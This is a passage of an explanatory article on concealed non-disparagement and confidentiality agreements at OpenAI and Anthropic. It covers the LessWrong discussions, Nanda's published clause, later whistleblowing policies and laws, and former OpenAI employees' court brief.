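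Secrecy made a signer's position worse. A commenter observed that knowing an evaluator owns OpenAI equity is different from knowing that they agreed to be "beholden" to the company to keep it, and that the contract forbade the evaluator to mention the agreement. Clause 10 made no exception for telling a new employer, although answering a government ethics form that asked about such agreements might have counted as a legally required disclosure. Without such a form, a signer who took the duty to disclose seriously would have had to turn down the job or break the contract.

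In another LessWrong thread, *simeon c's Shortform*, a commenter who had once worked at OpenAI for a month argued that signing a secret non-disparagement agreement should probably disqualify a person from jobs in which their silence about an organisation might matter. The commenter had signed ordinary NDAs with OpenAI at least three times and thought this totally reasonable, since such agreements leave people free to talk about what they learn elsewhere. The proposed rule is sensible for future appointments, but it seems harsh on people who had signed within seven days under threat of losing their equity, perhaps years before anyone offered them such a job.

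### Barnes on what really keeps people quiet

Barnes is the only person on the post's list of senior policy and evaluation staff who said she had signed the agreement and described how it affected her. She remembered assuming that its non-disparagement clause couldn't possibly allow OpenAI to sue her for saying something true and reasonable. More recent legal advice was that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She had sold all her equity in 2023 to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work, and was pretty sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take the equity back or block the sale.

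As far as she could recall, the financial penalties never affected her decisions. She thought signing had probably had some effect anyway, because she wanted a reputation for honoring agreements she signed, so that AI companies, for example, could trust her with confidential information. A clause can therefore influence someone who keeps promises even if no court would enforce it.

She nevertheless believed that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a small circle. She attributed this mainly to causes other than non-disparagement agreements. Confidentiality agreements forbid any criticism that draws on what a person saw inside a company. Companies also have informal power over critics, since they can be less willing to collaborate on research, enforce confidentiality selectively, or make life harder for a critic's colleagues.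 Researchers also generally want to be neutral experts rather than advocates.

This is one person's account, and people sometimes misjudge what influences them. It is still more direct evidence than anything else in the thread, and Kokotajlo's case supports the point about confidentiality. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Exodus* that Kokotajlo was still under an NDA after refusing the exit agreement. If Barnes is right, someone can post a truthful canary and still be holding a lot back.

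Besides dropping the clause, she wanted clear protection for employees who report safety concerns, even when this means disclosing confidential information. She also liked Paul Christiano's idea that a company could mark certain public statements as "underlined" and let its employees anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions to them. She thought a promise to pause development at some level of capability until safeguards were ready would be an excellent candidate for underlining.

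### After the first week

The post has no dated note after 1 June 2024, and its list still names five senior people. One of them, Christiano, has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. His appointment is not evidence of what he signed when he left the company.

The canaries post is not among the 50 that LessWrong picked for its "Best of" collection after its annual review, which covered posts from 2024. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, readers nominated 671 of the year's 4,826 posts, and 196 of those received a written review and a positive vote total. A post needs a written review to reach the final vote. In June 2026 GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site, showed the canaries post with 291 points but no written review. The collection does include an essay on a closely related conflict of interest, which argues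 that AI companies should pay their risk evaluators in cash instead of equity.

Some readers also bet on the answers. Garrett Baker opened a market on Manifold, a site where people trade predictions for play money, titled *Which of the names below will I receive significant evidence are NOT…* For each of the nine people, traders predicted whether Baker would receive significant evidence by the end of 2024 that the person was not bound. Three questions resolved yes, those on Irving, Painter and Barnes. Barnes's took some discussion because Baker had misread her comment as saying that OpenAI had not released her from the whole non-disparagement agreement, and she had to ask what Baker meant.

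The market probabilities for the other six fell from between 59% and 70% in September 2024 to 6% or 7% by January 2025. Traders were betting on whether evidence would reach Baker before the deadline, so the probabilities could fall as it approached even if nobody had concluded that the six were bound. One trader who bet no in December said it was "just" because there were only 18 days left. Another guessed that the remaining people were not bound but wouldn't talk about it before the end of the year. Someone with that view could also expect to profit by betting no.

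The original rules accepted first-, second- or third-hand reports, but in December Baker rejected a LessWrong comment as "not direct enough", saying that investor confidence required direct evidence. Zwetsloot was still on the list at 6%, although aysja and Scholl had recorded months earlier that he said he never signed.

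## What happened when the same question was put to Anthropic and other labs?

About a month after the canaries post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also used concealed non-disparagement agreements. He said he was confident of this based on private information he couldn't share. According to Habryka, Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about the company, or anything that might hurt its business, and never to tell anyone about the promise. He knew of no threat to take away vested equity, as there had been at OpenAI, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

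One current Anthropic employee first thought Habryka meant that everyone at the company had signed, and was puzzled because they had reread their own contract a few days earlier and found nothing of the kind. Habryka added "at least some" to his post. He had deliberately grouped current and former staff together to make his sources harder to identify, and he declined to estimate how many people had signed.

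A reader then asked whether anyone from Anthropic wanted to deny being under such an agreement, in effect asking for canaries. A former employee who had left in June 2023 wrote that they were not under one. Another commenter replied, "Neither is Daniel Kokotajlo", who was free only because he had refused to sign. The former employee then added that Anthropic had never offered them such an agreement or any incentive to sign one. A current employee said the same, and said they would refuse if Anthropic ever asked them to sign an agreement that required them to hide its existence.

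The original canary only covers whether a person is free to criticise a company now, which is enough to decide whether to trust their opinion of it. To learn how the company treats its staff, outsiders also need to know what it offered them. Current employees can't help much with that and, as one commenter pointed out, current OpenAI staff would not have seen the exit paperwork either.

### Anthropic's answer

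Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied for the company on LessWrong, which collects his statements under *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He posted from a new account, but Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed on Twitter that the reply was Anthropic's official position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included "standard" non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had come to recognise that this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed them could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

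By that account, Anthropic started changing its contracts two days after the canaries post, but did not tell the public until Habryka pressed it to. One commenter thought Anthropic should have spoken up when the OpenAI news broke.

McCandlish also expressed regret that "some previous agreements were unclear" about whether signers could disclose them. Habryka wrote that this seemed to him "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew about had plainly forbidden disclosure. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had previously worked at Anthropic, confirmed that his own agreement had been very explicit on this point, but said he wouldn't be greatly surprised if McCandlish didn't know about it. McCandlish answered that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one. Habryka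 wanted a plain yes and thought he still hadn't got one. Another reader thought "unclear" was normal language for a spokesperson and told Habryka he had already won.

Nanda later published his clause, which was clear. The exchange does not establish whether McCandlish knew of such clauses when he wrote his first comment.

aysja complained that the statement had skipped Habryka's two main points, the secrecy and the financial pressure, and asked whether Anthropic had put the terms to everyone who left or only to some. Habryka also questioned the phrase "narrow cases", since a clause that appears by default in every severance agreement sounds like the opposite of narrow. Someone replied that companies usually offer severance only to people they fire or lay off, and that the person who left in June 2023 had been offered nothing. Habryka agreed that this would make the statement substantially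 more accurate. He then asked whether people who resigned had also received severance agreements. Neither of McCandlish's comments answers that.

### Nanda's agreement

Nanda left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. He received a cash payment for signing a separation agreement and had no equity to lose. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who explained the agreement and negotiated some changes, but Nanda did not push back on the concealed non-disparagement clause. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning down the money.

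In the clause he published, each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other. It exempted disclosures that British whistleblowing law protects, reports of crimes to the police and of regulatory breaches to a regulator, and participation in any resulting investigation. It also exempted a farewell letter he had written to Anthropic's staff. A second clause required both sides to keep secret the "terms and existence" of the agreement and the circumstances in which his work there ended. He negotiated two limited exceptions to the secrecy but preferred not to publish them.

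When McCandlish's statement appeared, Nanda asked whether Anthropic still meant to enforce old agreements on every subject except safety. He argued that if the company thought it wrong to ask future employees for this promise, it should also want to release past employees from it. Anthropic then released him from both clauses at his request. He encouraged others to write to the company, but could not guarantee that it would release everyone.

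Nanda said he was broadly a fan of Anthropic and didn't think it had acted that badly, though he disliked concealed non-disparagement in general. His biggest criticism was that the company was too willing to push AI capabilities forward without clear public reasons. He also did not believe he was the person Habryka had in mind, which would mean at least two people had received such an offer.

### How it compares with OpenAI

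OpenAI and Anthropic differed most in what people lost by refusing to sign. At OpenAI, they risked losing vested equity. As far as anyone has shown, Anthropic offered extra money, so people who refused were no worse off. Anthropic also seems to have asked fewer people. OpenAI routinely gave departing staff its General Release, while Anthropic's terms came with severance, and at least one person who left Anthropic never saw them.

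Anthropic's known agreement was, if anything, stricter about secrecy than OpenAI's. Clause 10 of OpenAI's agreement required signatories to keep its terms secret, while Nanda's agreement with Anthropic also barred him from disclosing that it existed.

OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement obligations, but not those with mutual agreements, and some of its emails left the confidentiality clause in force. Anthropic's general statement protected only people who raised safety concerns, but it let everyone who had signed an agreement say so. Nanda's clause was mutual, so he would have remained bound under OpenAI's rule, but Anthropic released him.

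Letting signers disclose the clause makes canaries much less necessary, because outsiders no longer have to infer from silence who is bound.

### The defence that everyone does it

A commenter who had founded a startup argued that both clauses are standard. Two severance templates they had been given, one from a leading investor and one from a leading law firm, contained both, as did the top three search results for a severance template. They had also asked Claude, which estimated that 70–80% of startups would use a similar non-disparagement clause and 80–90% a similar confidentiality clause. (Claude is Anthropic's own model, and its guess is not a survey.)

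The commenter thought the reasons were usually innocent. A company often can't publicly answer an angry employee it has fired without creating legal risk or exposing other people's private information. Confidentiality keeps other staff from learning what one person received and demanding the same. Anyone who wants to criticise the company can decline a few weeks' or months' pay, which is very different from giving up vested equity.

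Another commenter accepted that a company might reasonably pay someone not to complain about being fired, but argued that a much narrower contract would be enough. It could let the person say that they had signed it, and criticise the company years later using public information. This reply is particularly persuasive on secrecy, because an employer can hide the size of a payment without hiding what the person promised in return.

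A commenter who posts as kave thought it somewhat bad if a lawyer had put the clauses in the first draft and no employee had ever objected, because Anthropic ought to catch such mistakes. Kave thought it would be considerably worse if the leadership had asked for the clauses, or had insisted on keeping them when someone wanted them out. A critic of the company later alleged that Anthropic had refused one employee's request to remove them, but did not identify the employee.

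Even if the clauses were boilerplate, that mainly excuses Anthropic's motive for using them. Anthropic did not rely on this defence for long, since it conceded in a statement that using the clauses routinely conflicted with its mission.

### What the denials contributed

A private source told Habryka about Anthropic's agreements; nobody discovered them by noticing who was silent. Habryka's post led Nanda to seek release from his own agreement and then speak openly. One commenter worried that the source might have broken a promise of secrecy, and wanted people to be able to trust each other's promises even when they opposed the company involved. Habryka would not say whether the source had broken such a promise. Someone else replied that a breach matters less if the source could foresee that the company would drop the agreement once it found out.

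The denials helped to show how common the practice was, but they could not have refuted Habryka, who had claimed only that at least one such agreement existed. The former employee's statement that Anthropic had offered them nothing helped persuade him that "narrow" might be fair. One answer is a very small sample, though it came from someone who had actually left.

### Promises and laws since 2024

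On 4 June 2024, a few weeks before Habryka's post, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to accept four principles. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned the signatories were not yet regulated.

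Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement forbidding criticism over "risk-related concerns", or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. The other principles would give staff an anonymous way to report concerns, a culture of open criticism, and protection if they published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories did not ask for freedom to criticise a company on other subjects or to disclose a non-disparagement clause. Nanda signed while his concealed agreement with Anthropic was still in force, which readers of the letter could not have known.

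Anthropic has since put a version of the first principle into its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the version effective from 8 July 2026, the company promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations in a way that could discourage current or former employees, or job candidates, from publicly raising safety concerns about it. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must let the signer raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists. Anthropic can therefore still pay someone not to criticise it on other matters, such as its management or products. Outside reviewers of its risk reports have more freedom, because they must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

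OpenAI's broadest promise is still the one it made in May 2024, which covers criticism on any subject. That summer five senators sent the company a letter, published by the U.S. Senate, asking it to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Kwon replied that, with some exceptions, it would not enforce them, NDTV reported.

OpenAI has not carried that promise into its whistleblowing policy. Neither the main text of its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) nor that of the much longer *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which replaced it, mentions non-disparagement. Under the current policy, staff may report misconduct or safety concerns internally, or go to an outside authority without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate. However, the policy lists media leaks of confidential information as misconduct, and an appendix for the European Union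 explains that the law there protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the revision that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less. *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that Google DeepMind's staff came under the general code of conduct of its parent company, Alphabet. Meta's own code referred to a whistleblowing policy, and xAI had described its arrangements in a survey. None of the three had published a whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers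 at AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies on whether they explicitly state that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing, and five scored zero.

AIWI warned that internal policies generally give employees no enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so, and that standard American employment contracts often disclaim such rights. This applies to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

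Legislation is harder for a company to withdraw, but it covers less speech. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes it as protecting reports that a company has violated the act and disclosures of specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety. Neither category includes ordinary criticism or the mere fact that someone has signed a non-disparagement clause. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, although The Information reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill meant to cover safety concerns that existing statutes miss, had not passed Congress by late January 2026.

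| Promise or law | Ordinary criticism | Reports of danger or lawbreaking | Revealing that a clause exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn* (a request) | No | Yes, including in public | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's promise of May 2024 | Yes, unless the agreement was mutual | Yes, with the same exception | Depends on the release email |
| OpenAI's policy of January 2026 | No | Yes, internally and to authorities | Not mentioned |
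| Anthropic's policy of July 2026 | No | Safety concerns, including in public | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes | No |

### Twelve former employees in court

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots and the mission that had attracted them. The twelve included Kokotajlo, Hilton and Gretchen Krueger, who had all answered the canaries post.

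One of the others, Todor Markov, alleged in a declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the lifetime non-disparagement agreements and how involved he was in them. This contradicts Altman's May 2024 statement that he had not known what was happening. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was still in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

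The brief is a stronger test of people's freedom to speak than a canary, because the twelve actually criticised OpenAI, under their own names and in a court filing. It doesn't show what each of them had signed, but Markov, at least, accused OpenAI's chief executive of lying while much of Markov's own money depended on the company.
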